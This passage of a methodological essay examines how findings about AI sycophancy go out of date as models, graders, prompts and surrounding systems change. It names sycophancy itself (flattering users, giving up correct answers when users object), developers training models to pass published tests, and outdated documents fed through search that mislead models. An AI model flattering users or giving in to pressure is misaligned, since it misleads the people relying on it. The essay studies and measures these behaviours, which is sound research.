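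Jang and colleagues are right that knowledge of mechanisms can justify a prediction, but the prediction is only as reliable as that knowledge, and people often understand a mechanism only after a prediction has failed. Few scholars of censorship, for example, were collecting data on camera phones before the phones had changed anything. The mechanism behind sycophancy is only partly understood. Researchers know that training on raters' choices can reward agreement, but they cannot calculate how much a particular change in training will alter a model's answers.

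Jang and colleagues disagree with Munger mainly about which research is worth funding. According to them, Munger's 2023 paper argues that fast-changing subjects are "too expensive for rigorous causal knowledge". He would like more descriptive research, which researchers can update cheaply once it is automated. Jang and colleagues would still study effects that may soon disappear, partly because nobody will be able to study them later. Both can be right about research on AI models. Automated tests are cheap enough to rerun on each new model, while an experiment with hundreds of people is a better investment if there is some reason to think the mechanism will outlast the model.

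### New features in AI models

The relevant characteristics of an AI model include its training, its size and everything its provider puts around it. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that came out in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study came out. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, but only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these figures do not describe the whole field.

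Iacono also argues that age in days is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. One can also count the releases since the test, or look at what he calls system distance, which covers changes around the model, such as how much it reasons, what it can search and what it remembers. Any of these three changes can make a model no longer comparable to those in older studies of sycophancy.

Earlier sycophancy studies mostly asked models for an immediate answer, but a model in a reasoning mode writes out intermediate steps first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, however, it disguised the sycophancy, because the model reached the user's answer through one-sided arguments or calculation errors. In three open models that the team examined internally, the tendency to side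 with the user changed during the reasoning rather than being settled when the model read the question.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found only a weak correlation between the length of the reasoning and sycophantic answers, positive for some models and negative for others. This gives researchers no consistent trend to extend to newer models, so they need to test a new reasoning mode directly.

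Memory can also invalidate a test. A typical sycophancy test asks the same question with and without the user's opinion and compares the answers. If the assistant remembers that opinion from an earlier conversation, it is present in both versions, so the comparison can't isolate the opinion's effect. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where the question is neutral but the stored memories contain a strong belief, a preference tied to the user's identity or a claim to expertise. Models often echo these memories without any pressure from the user.

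*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that use a memory system with models that receive the earlier conversations in full. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems increased sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to store. A provider could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic by changing how it extracts memories, without changing the model's weights. Ignoring all memories would not be ideal either, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

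Search tools can also change a model's answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without them. In 50 cases where the right recommendation had changed over time, the researchers showed models the same old evidence twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a date after it. The dates alone made little difference. When the text stated when the evidence stopped applying, one large model, Qwen-72B, switched to the new recommendation in all 50 cases. An old score from a model without search may therefore not describe the same model with search.

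Researchers can sometimes restore the overlap by switching a feature off, much as Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer limited their comparisons to the kinds of people found in both locations. A new model with memory and search turned off can be a fair comparison for an older one, but the result applies only to people who use it that way, which excludes many users of chat apps. Varying the features in the original study is better, because a team that tested its models with reasoning both on and off will have some evidence about later models that always reason.

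### When the model stays the same

A result can also become less accurate while the model stays the same, because the questions change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-weight models on 12 collections of dated material, including patents, legal cases and medical papers. They used each model's score on material from one year to predict its score on material from a later year, and the predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the years grew. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was 12 months old instead of one month old.

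The direction of change depended on the task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer material when predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better on newer questions about the news. Thomas and colleagues tracked accuracy, not sycophancy, but a sycophancy score could also shift if people started asking for advice about different things or learned to word their questions differently.

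The tools researchers use for scoring can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studied judges, which are models trained to grade other models' answers. Judges trained on older models' answers were worse at grading the answers of newer, stronger models, and training them on newer answers helped in every case. The loss was smaller for questions that mostly test knowledge than for olympiad mathematics, so a rate of decay measured on one kind of question may not apply to another.

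### Predicting the score of an untested model

Suppose that a new model has no feature that breaks the overlap. Researchers still need to know how close its score is likely to be to the scores of the models they tested. A simple statistical model splits each score into three parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + error

The overall mean is the average rate across the whole population of models. The model effect is how far one model's true rate is above or below that mean. The error comes from testing the model on a limited number of exchanges, and it shrinks as that number grows.

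The model effect of an untested model is unknown. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with new hospitals. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes predictions for patients' hospital stays. Predictions for a hospital in the training data could include an adjustment specific to that hospital, but predictions for 20 hospitals left out of the data had to rely on the part of the statistical model that all hospitals share.

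Take an invented example. A team tests 11 models and finds that they endorse the user in 50% of replies on average, with a standard deviation between models of 12 percentage points. The team collected so many replies from each model that it can ignore the error. For 11 models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.23, from the *t* distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The interval for the overall mean is:

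50 ± 2.23 × 12 / √11, or about 42% to 58%

The interval for the next model is:

50 ± 2.23 × 12 × √(1 + 1/11), or about 22% to 78%

The interval for the next model is much wider because it accounts for the differences between individual models as well as the uncertainty about their average. A new assistant could easily score 30% or 70% even if a newspaper reports that "AI models endorse users about half the time, give or take 8 points". A reader may wrongly take that report to mean that a new assistant will probably fall between 42% and 58%.

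Testing more models makes the mean much more precise but does far less for the prediction, as the same calculation shows with other numbers of models:

| Models tested | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% to 65% | 14% to 86% |
| 11 | 42% to 58% | 22% to 78% |
| 100 | 48% to 52% | 26% to 74% |

Collecting more replies from the same 11 models would not help with either interval. If the team had 1,000 replies from each model and treated all 11,000 as independent, it would get a misleadingly narrow interval of about 49% to 51%. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. In a comparison of models, the sample size is the number of models. Lin advises researchers with very few models to describe the ones they tested and not to generalise to others,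 and suggests at least 20 or so models for methods that estimate the variation between them.

Even a correct interval for the next model can mislead when the sample is small. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent interval in medicine, which predicts the true effect in a new study from the results of earlier ones. Over many meta-analyses, a 95% interval contains that effect 95% of the time on average. But when each meta-analysis has few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the possible effects, while a minority cover far fewer than 95% of them. A researcher with only one interval cannot tell which kind it is.

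Knowing a model's family can narrow the range of results to expect from it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for predicting the benchmark scores of untested models from those of tested models in the same family. For example, the scores of larger Qwen 2 models can be predicted from the scores of those with fewer than 8 billion parameters. This works because the tested models can be used to estimate what the family has in common. The method is less useful for a new generation, because the developer may have changed the data and the training.

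### When the next model comes from a different population

The interval of 22% to 78% depends on the assumption that the next model and the 11 tested models are independent draws from the same population. Both the independence and the shared population are doubtful, because a few companies with similar data and methods make most of the widely used models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this similarity in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in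 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These studies did not measure sycophancy, but they make it hard to treat models as independent.

Similarity between models has an effect that is easy to miss. The standard deviation of 12 points describes how much models differ at one time. It says nothing about how much they would all shift if the industry changed how it trains them. A fuller version of the equation would be:

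score = overall mean + period effect + model effect + error

If all 11 models come from one period, the team cannot estimate how much scores vary between periods and has to guess. Suppose it guesses that differences between periods account for 30% of the long-run variation in true scores. The 11 models then provide only as much information about the long-run mean as about three independent models would, and the interval for a model from a new period widens to roughly 13% to 87%.

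Shared methods can also make prediction easier. While developers keep using the same data and training, the next model may resemble the last one more closely than the wide interval suggests. Predictions are more likely to fail when developers change their methods, so a researcher who knows about the change has an advantage over one who has only the scores. This supports Jang and colleagues' argument for studying mechanisms, although developers often keep the relevant details secret.

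### Findings that developers act on

Developers sometimes change their methods because of the research. For example, a team might show that an assistant often capitulates, meaning that it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The developer reads the paper and adds training conversations in which the assistant politely sticks to the correct answer. Another team then repeats the test on the next model and finds almost no capitulation. The original finding was right about the earlier model, and the new result differs because the developer acted on that finding.

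Jang and colleagues relate this kind of change to the work of two economists. Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. When authorities published death rates from surgery, for example, hospitals had reason to prefer healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients are believed to have got worse. AI companies likewise have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-known benchmarks. Robert Lucas argued that relationships in economic data change because people learn and adapt, and that researchers can partly predict those changes by studying what people stand to gain.

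A developer may repair the fault itself or only the behaviour that the test measures. If it trained the model on conversations that closely resemble the published test, the assistant may keep its answer in those conversations but still give in when a user words the objection differently. New test conversations that the developer could not have seen can show which it did. Researchers need the old snapshot to recheck the original result. Once the provider withdraws it, they have to rely on what the first team saved, which is one reason Lin recommends archiving the exact prompts and the complete, unedited replies.

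Lucas's point suggests which findings developers will act on soonest. An assistant that abandons a correct sum under pressure annoys users and embarrasses its developer, and nobody benefits from leaving the fault in place. People like flattery about personal matters, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, so developers have less reason to remove it. Findings about capitulation on facts should therefore go out of date sooner than findings about flattery, and the small comparison in *Narration-of-Thought* fits this. Public embarrassment can change the incentive, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

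When developers fix a fault, the claim that current models have it becomes false, but a claim about how training causes it can remain true. If ordinary preference training makes models capitulate unless developers add a countermeasure, the fault should return when a company leaves that countermeasure out.

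## Telling a changed model from a changed test

Suppose one team finds that an assistant gives in to 30% of users' objections, and a year later another team finds that its successor gives in to 15%. The developer may have partly fixed the fault, but the second team may also have used easier questions, a more lenient grader or a different interface. Researchers have to rule out these differences in testing before they attribute the drop to the model.

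### Five sources of difference

| What differs | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The provider puts a newer snapshot behind the same name. | Test two dated snapshots and keep everything else the same. |
| The surrounding system | The provider adds a line to the chat app's system prompt. | Use the same interface, settings and tools both times. |
| The questions | The second test has more questions that the model finds hard. | Ask the same questions in the same words. |
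| The grader | A different AI model decides which replies are sycophantic. | Grade the old and new replies with one grader. |
| Chance | The model happens to pick different words. | Run the same test on the same version several times. |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, uses most of these controls. The researchers gave every checkpoint the same 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions, with the same prompt formats, sampling settings and grader. But an AI model wrote each objection to challenge the checkpoint's own first answer, so checkpoints that answered differently faced different objections.

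Running the same model more than once shows how much of a difference between versions is due to chance. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two snapshots. Two runs of the March snapshot differed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June snapshot differed on 7.0%. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

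The rate of a behaviour can be stable even when individual replies vary. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* sent each prompt three times to each of four chat apps. For the measures that an AI grader scored, all three replies got the same label in only 76% of cases. Yet repeating the comparison of apps and APIs with each of the three runs led to the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons.

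Those comparisons also show how much the surrounding system can affect results. Across four measures of social sycophancy, 82% of ChatGPT's results were sycophantic in the app and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, at 68%, than in the app, at 61%. Comparing last year's API score for ChatGPT with this year's app score could therefore show an 18-point rise even if the model had not changed.

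Researchers can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to API scores, because the direction of the difference between API and app results varies, even for one company. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app.

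Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API tests from October 2025 with tests that another project had run in August, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting professional help). In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

Scores for GPT-4o, which both projects tested in the same way, hardly changed. A different grader or simulated user would probably have moved both models' scores, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation. The change most likely happened on OpenAI's side, but the data can't show whether it was in the weights or the surrounding system. The team had used gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias rather than a fixed snapshot. Each result also comes from only 14 conversations.

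### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute about a changed model began in July 2023, when Chen and colleagues released the first version of their paper. They had asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and they took the paper as confirmation.

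Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without checking any of them. So Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The model's default answer had changed, which looked like a lost ability on a test made up only of primes.

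Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers gives separate figures for the two kinds of number:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version did no better than chance. The March version seems to have had some real ability, yet Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

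A person who answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. The March version's score is therefore no evidence of any greater ability, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the same shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that the March version often listed the factors it needed to try and then declared the number prime without trying them.

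Chen and colleagues' result on programming had a similar problem. They gave the models 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs and checks their output. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Chat apps use these marks to display code neatly, but LeetCode could not run code that included them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

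In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. The share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. This is a gain of nine programs on only 50 exercises, and if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points. The improvement is therefore uncertain, but the fall to 10% no longer appears. The formatting still mattered to companies whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly, and the prompt had asked for code only. The 10% counts only correct programs in the requested form, while the 70% also includes correct programs that came with extra text.

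### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the dispute by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that models get their capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for each update, while developers regularly change their behaviour by fine-tuning them. This division is less clear now that developers also use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models better at mathematics and programming. But a small update can still greatly change how a model responds to a given prompt.

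Repeated success on a well-designed test shows that a model has a capability, but failure with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks it. Another of Chen and colleagues' tests, which asked how many "happy numbers" there were in a short range, illustrates this. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1.

GPT-4's accuracy on these questions fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. A new default answer can't explain this drop as it did for the primes, because the March version had given correct answers of several different sizes. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version did not follow this instruction. Its replies averaged 10 characters, compared with 2,164 in March. Without the instruction, the two versions performed about equally well, with the March version scoring 27.0% and the June version 32.0%.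 To show that GPT-4 had lost the capability, researchers would have had to find a prompt that made the June version work through the steps and show that it still failed.

A sycophantic assistant that agrees that 91 is prime when a user insists may well factorise 91 correctly when someone simply asks. So researchers who want to know how often users encounter sycophancy need prompts that resemble what users write, rather than the prompt that brings out a model's best answer.

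Results about model behaviour depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor named this as one of three hard problems in testing language models, since a result may come from the prompt and not from anything lasting in the model. Reusing the exact prompt rules out a change in the question, but a new model might react differently to that particular wording. If researchers word a user's objection in ten ways and the newer model gives in less often with all ten, they have much better evidence that it has become less sycophantic.

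### What closed models allow researchers to conclude

Many of these controls require information that companies do not publish. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with closed models, which turn input text into output text by a hidden procedure.

The versioning problem is that a provider may change the system behind a model name, or withdraw it before anyone can repeat the study. The credit assignment problem is that researchers can't tell which part of the system caused a behaviour. A flattering reply might come from the language model's weights, a hidden system prompt or a filter that rewrites harsh answers.

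Researchers usually see only a model's final text. With an open-weight model, they can also read the probability the model gives to each possible answer. They might find that a user's objection lowers the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 60%. A test that records only the model's most likely answer would miss this drop, because the answer stays the same.

Michaelov and colleagues set out which conclusions each kind of model can support:

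| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Enough | Enough |
| Produce a solution that others can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Only if researchers can deal with versioning | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if they can deal with versioning and credit assignment | Enough |
| Explain a behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if they can deal with all three problems | Enough |
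| Explain a behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may require training data or code |

They say that providers could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and assuring users of both, but that they know of no provider that does all of this. Anthropic's promise of fixed identifiers is a partial solution, since the company still withdraws its models.

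Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for most of this research. For sycophancy, this would exclude the products that most people use. They accept an exception for research on how AI affects people, which they think should generally use the systems people have. This exception covers a good deal of sycophancy research. A study that claims only that ChatGPT's app flattered users in a given month doesn't need to identify which component was responsible. But if the researchers blame the model's training, they face the credit assignment problem again.

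Even when a model's weights are open, the same weights can give different results on different hardware or software, so researchers need to record both. The model may also have seen the test questions during training, which outsiders can check only if the developer publishes the training data.

### Graders that change

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of AI grader matters by repeating a test called SycEval. In SycEval, a model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, a user objects, and the model answers again. A grader decides whether each answer is correct, and a change in correctness between the two counts as sycophancy.

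The team collected replies to 400 questions from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had two graders assess the same text with the same instructions. GPT-4o, the grader in the original SycEval, found 93 cases of sycophancy under the strongest kind of objection. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 40, and only 29 cases were on both lists. If one team had used GPT-4o in 2025 and another had used Gemini in 2026, they could have reported a fall in sycophancy from 23% to 10% even though the model had not changed.

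Researchers can separate the two effects by regrading the old replies. Let S(m, g) be the share of model m's replies that grader g marks as sycophantic. The reported change is then the sum of two parts:

S(new, g₂) − S(old, g₁) = [S(new, g₂) − S(old, g₂)] + [S(old, g₂) − S(old, g₁)]

The first bracket compares the two models under the same grader, and the second compares the two graders on the same replies. In the invented example at the start of this section, the measured rate of sycophancy fell from 30% to 15%. If the new grader marks 18% of the old replies as sycophantic, the change of model accounts for 3 of the 15 points and the change of grader for the other 12.

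Researchers can regrade an old model's replies even after the provider has withdrawn the model, as long as the first team saved the complete replies. They can also use a new grader if the old one is gone. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* used the GPT-4o snapshot of 20 November 2024 as its grader, and OpenAI will withdraw that snapshot from its API in January 2027. Researchers who want to compare later models with that study will then have to regrade its replies with a different grader, which is possible because all 57,000 have been released.

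A single grader may still treat the two models unequally. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using AI models to judge search results, warns that graders tend to prefer text from their own model family and that they change as providers update or retire them. It recommends regularly checking graders against human judgements. For sycophancy, that means having people label a sample of replies from both the old and the new model. An open-weight grader avoids the risk of withdrawal but needs the same checks, because an old grader may struggle with newer models' answers.

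Grading errors also matter more as models improve. If a grader wrongly marks 3% of good replies as sycophantic, a model that never gives in will still score 3%. Pulipaka and colleagues read 20 of the 40 cases that Gemini had found, choosing ones where their own grader disagreed. In 11 of the 20, the model had kept its correct answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because of its wording or format.

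### Tests that share a name

In the other nine of the 20 replies, the model had given a wrong answer and corrected it after the user objected. Gemini graded these correctly. SycEval counts them as sycophancy because its definition includes any change in correctness, even from wrong to right.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported sycophancy in 58% of cases across three models. The model moved to a correct answer in 44% of cases ("progressive" sycophancy) and to an incorrect one in 15% ("regressive" sycophancy). If sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, only the 15% clearly qualifies. Some of those models might also have changed their answers if the user had simply asked again.

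*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELEPHANT, a test that uses requests for personal advice, most of which have no correct answer. The test builds on the sociological idea of "face", the favourable image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. GPT-4o graded whether each reply protected the user's face, for example by reassuring them, hedging its advice or accepting their description of the situation without question. On average, models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for humans.

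The two tests seem to disagree about Gemini:

| | SycEval | ELEPHANT, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mathematics and medicine | Personal advice and conflicts |
| What counts as sycophancy | A change in correctness after an objection | Reassuring, hedging, accepting the user's framing, suggesting only ways of coping, or clearing a user who was at fault |
| Gemini model tested | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
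| Gemini's rank | Most sycophantic of three | Least sycophantic of eight |

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites the two teams' rankings of Gemini as a sign that researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. The tests do measure different behaviours, but the rankings are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the teams tested different Gemini models and compared them with different rivals. In SycEval, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 62% and ChatGPT's was 57%, and Gemini could have ranked highest just because it accepted more valid corrections.

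Pulipaka and colleagues provide more direct evidence that ELEPHANT measures something other than giving in to the user. They wrote 50 pairs of replies, each pair sharing the same warm opening and reasoning. One reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other just agreed with the user. ELEPHANT's measure of reassurance marked all 50 of the sound replies as sycophantic, and 48 of the replies that just agreed. Its measure of framing did better, marking 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the others, but it no longer separated good advice from flattery once the team varied the style of the replies.

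They then had a model write 200 deliberately cold replies. These scored close to the best possible on ELEPHANT's measures of reassurance and hedging, but the team's own grader rated 57% of them as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. A developer could therefore improve an assistant's ELEPHANT score by making it less kind. This experiment left out ELEPHANT's test of moral judgements, and the team's grader is an AI model whose ratings other researchers might dispute.

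The meaning of sycophancy has also shifted. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted them by the behaviour they studied. Early papers focused on stated opinions and false claims, and later ones added praise, emotional reassurance and one-sided framing. Open agreement with factual errors was covered in 44 papers, and open agreement with opinions in 30. Only 12 covered praise for the user's abilities or character, and one covered subtler forms of this, such as lowering the standard for feedback.

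The same team surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They broadly agreed that siding with a user's mistaken position and open flattery count as sycophancy, but were divided about a gentle tone or softened criticism. This division helps explain how OpenAI could report that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 while tests with ELEPHANT still found a lot of it, since the report and the tests may refer to different behaviours.

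A test can change while keeping its name. The first version of ELEPHANT measured five behaviours, and the later version measures four. A model originally failed the moral test if it cleared a poster whom the Reddit community had blamed, but now it fails if it clears both sides of the same conflict. A model that always sides with the person asking fails both versions, but one that is consistently too lenient towards a certain kind of behaviour might fail only the first. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so researchers need to record the versions of both the test and the model.

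### Findings that were never sound

When researchers can't reproduce an older result, it may have been true of the original model but not of the new one. It may also have been wrong from the start, because of chance or a badly designed test. The two explanations are easy to confuse when the only evidence comes from newer models.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested five prompting techniques that earlier papers had claimed affect how well models reason. These included asking the model to think step by step, telling it that it was an expert and adding an emotional appeal. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on questions they had checked by hand. Almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference, and the researchers pointed to weak methods in the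 earlier work.

Weak methods are a plausible explanation, but it is also plausible that some techniques have become less effective as models changed. If developers have trained newer models to write out their reasoning without being asked, asking for it adds little. This kind of advice can go out of date within months. In Chen and colleagues' test on happy numbers, the instruction to think step by step raised the accuracy of GPT-4's March version by 57 percentage points and that of the June version by 3. A team with access only to the June version might have concluded that the earlier benefit was never real. For GPT-3.5 the change went the other way, from a loss of 2 points in March to a gain of 21 in June.

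The best way to tell the two apart is to repeat the original test on the original version. If this reproduces the old result and the new model gives a different one, the finding has decayed. If it does not, the finding was probably unsound, unless the first team left out some detail of its procedure. When the original version is no longer available, researchers can still regrade the saved replies and check the questions for flaws. They can also run the test on open-weight models from the same period, though these may differ from the original in ways that affect the result.

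By this standard, the claim that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising primes was never sound, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with the same two snapshots. The claim that its default answer had changed was sound, but it applied only to those snapshots. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3.5 versions in the study, so nobody can repeat that part. But Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' replies, so anyone can still check how many of the numbers were prime.

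## Tracking sycophancy from one model version to the next

Comparing two versions of a model can show a change but not a trend. To find out whether assistants are becoming less sycophantic over the years, researchers need comparable results from the same test on a series of models. Tests also become outdated, because newer models may pass almost every question or developers may train on the questions. Over a long series, scores therefore need to stay comparable even when the test changes.

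### Building a series

A series starts with a core set of questions, worded the same way for every model. If the test is a conversation, researchers also have to keep the model's conversation partner the same. Pulipaka and colleagues built FIGS from 500 scenarios in which one AI model plays a user with a set personality and plan, and another grades the whole conversation. The simulated user's wording varies because it reacts to what the assistant writes, but the scenarios, the simulated user and the grader stay the same for every assistant. The simulated user is an open-weight model, so no provider can withdraw it halfway through the series.

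*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how much these choices matter. In its test, a simulated user with a mistaken belief argues with an assistant for up to 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 51% of the false beliefs within 5 turns, 93% within 10 and 97% within 25. The rates also depended on how capable and adaptable the simulated user was. A team that lengthened the conversations or upgraded the simulated user partway through a series could therefore measure a change in sycophancy even if the assistants had not changed.

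Researchers should also keep some questions private. If they write 400 questions and randomly choose 200 to publish, the two halves should be about equally hard. Suppose an old model gives in on 30% of both halves, while its successor gives in on 5% of the published questions and 20% of the private ones. The 10-point fall on the private questions is the better estimate of the improvement. The extra 15-point fall on the published ones suggests the developer trained on them or on very similar ones. Testing a closed model means sending the private questions to its provider, so a careful team uses only some of them each time and then replaces those.

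Replies vary from run to run, so each question needs several attempts. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend 15 to 25. But repeats can't make up for a lack of questions, because replies to the same question tend to resemble each other. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171. Statisticians allow for this with a standard formula, in which *n* is the number of responses, *m* the number per prompt and ρ the correlation:

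effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 8,830 / (1 + 24.2 × 0.171) ≈ 1,700

The responses carry about as much information as one response to each of 1,700 different prompts. Keough acknowledges that the paper's confidence intervals are therefore too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. A team with a fixed budget usually learns more from adding prompts than from repeating the ones it has.

The team also needs to keep every reply in full, with the model's identifier, the date, the settings and the grader's name. Keough did not record which grader scored each response. The grading program could switch to another Gemini model when it reached its usage limit, and a second program used a third model. Keough found no sign of a switch in the scores but can't rule one out.

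A team can cheaply check the test itself by running its own copy of one open-weight model as a control every time it repeats the test. The control's score should stay the same apart from chance, so a clear shift means that something in the test has changed. Dated snapshots need testing only once or twice, but aliases and chat apps need regular tests because providers can change the system behind them.

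Researchers can also build a series in a single session, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with 54 models. They had Claude Sonnet 4 grade all the replies and arranged the results by release date. There was only one round of grading, so the grader could not drift between years. But such a series can include only models that are still available. The researchers also counted replies as evenly balanced when the grader found no arguments for or against the user's leaning, which happened in 24% of cases. If newer models give answers without arguments more or less often than older ones, counting them as balanced could hide a trend.

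### Linking an old test to a new one

Before dropping an old test, researchers should run both tests on some of the same models. They can then use linking, which places scores from different tests on one scale by means of the models or questions they share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for tests of AI capability, using the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

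This is the same S-shaped curve that preference training uses to turn reward scores into probabilities. Each model has an ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with ability.

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the old test has an ability of 1. It scores only 50% on the new test, so the new test has a difficulty of 1. The model's successor takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its ability one unit above the difficulty, at 2. The formula then predicts the score it would have had on the old test:

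| Model | Ability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Successor | 2 | 88% (predicted) | 73% |

If nobody had run the older model on the new test, the team would have had a score of 73% for both models and could not have told an improvement in the model from a change in the test's difficulty. One shared model is the minimum, and it is enough here only because the example fixes the slope. If the new test's slope were 2, the successor's 73% would mean an ability of 1.5 and a predicted score of 82% on the old test. Researchers need several shared models, with a range of scores, to estimate the slope as well.

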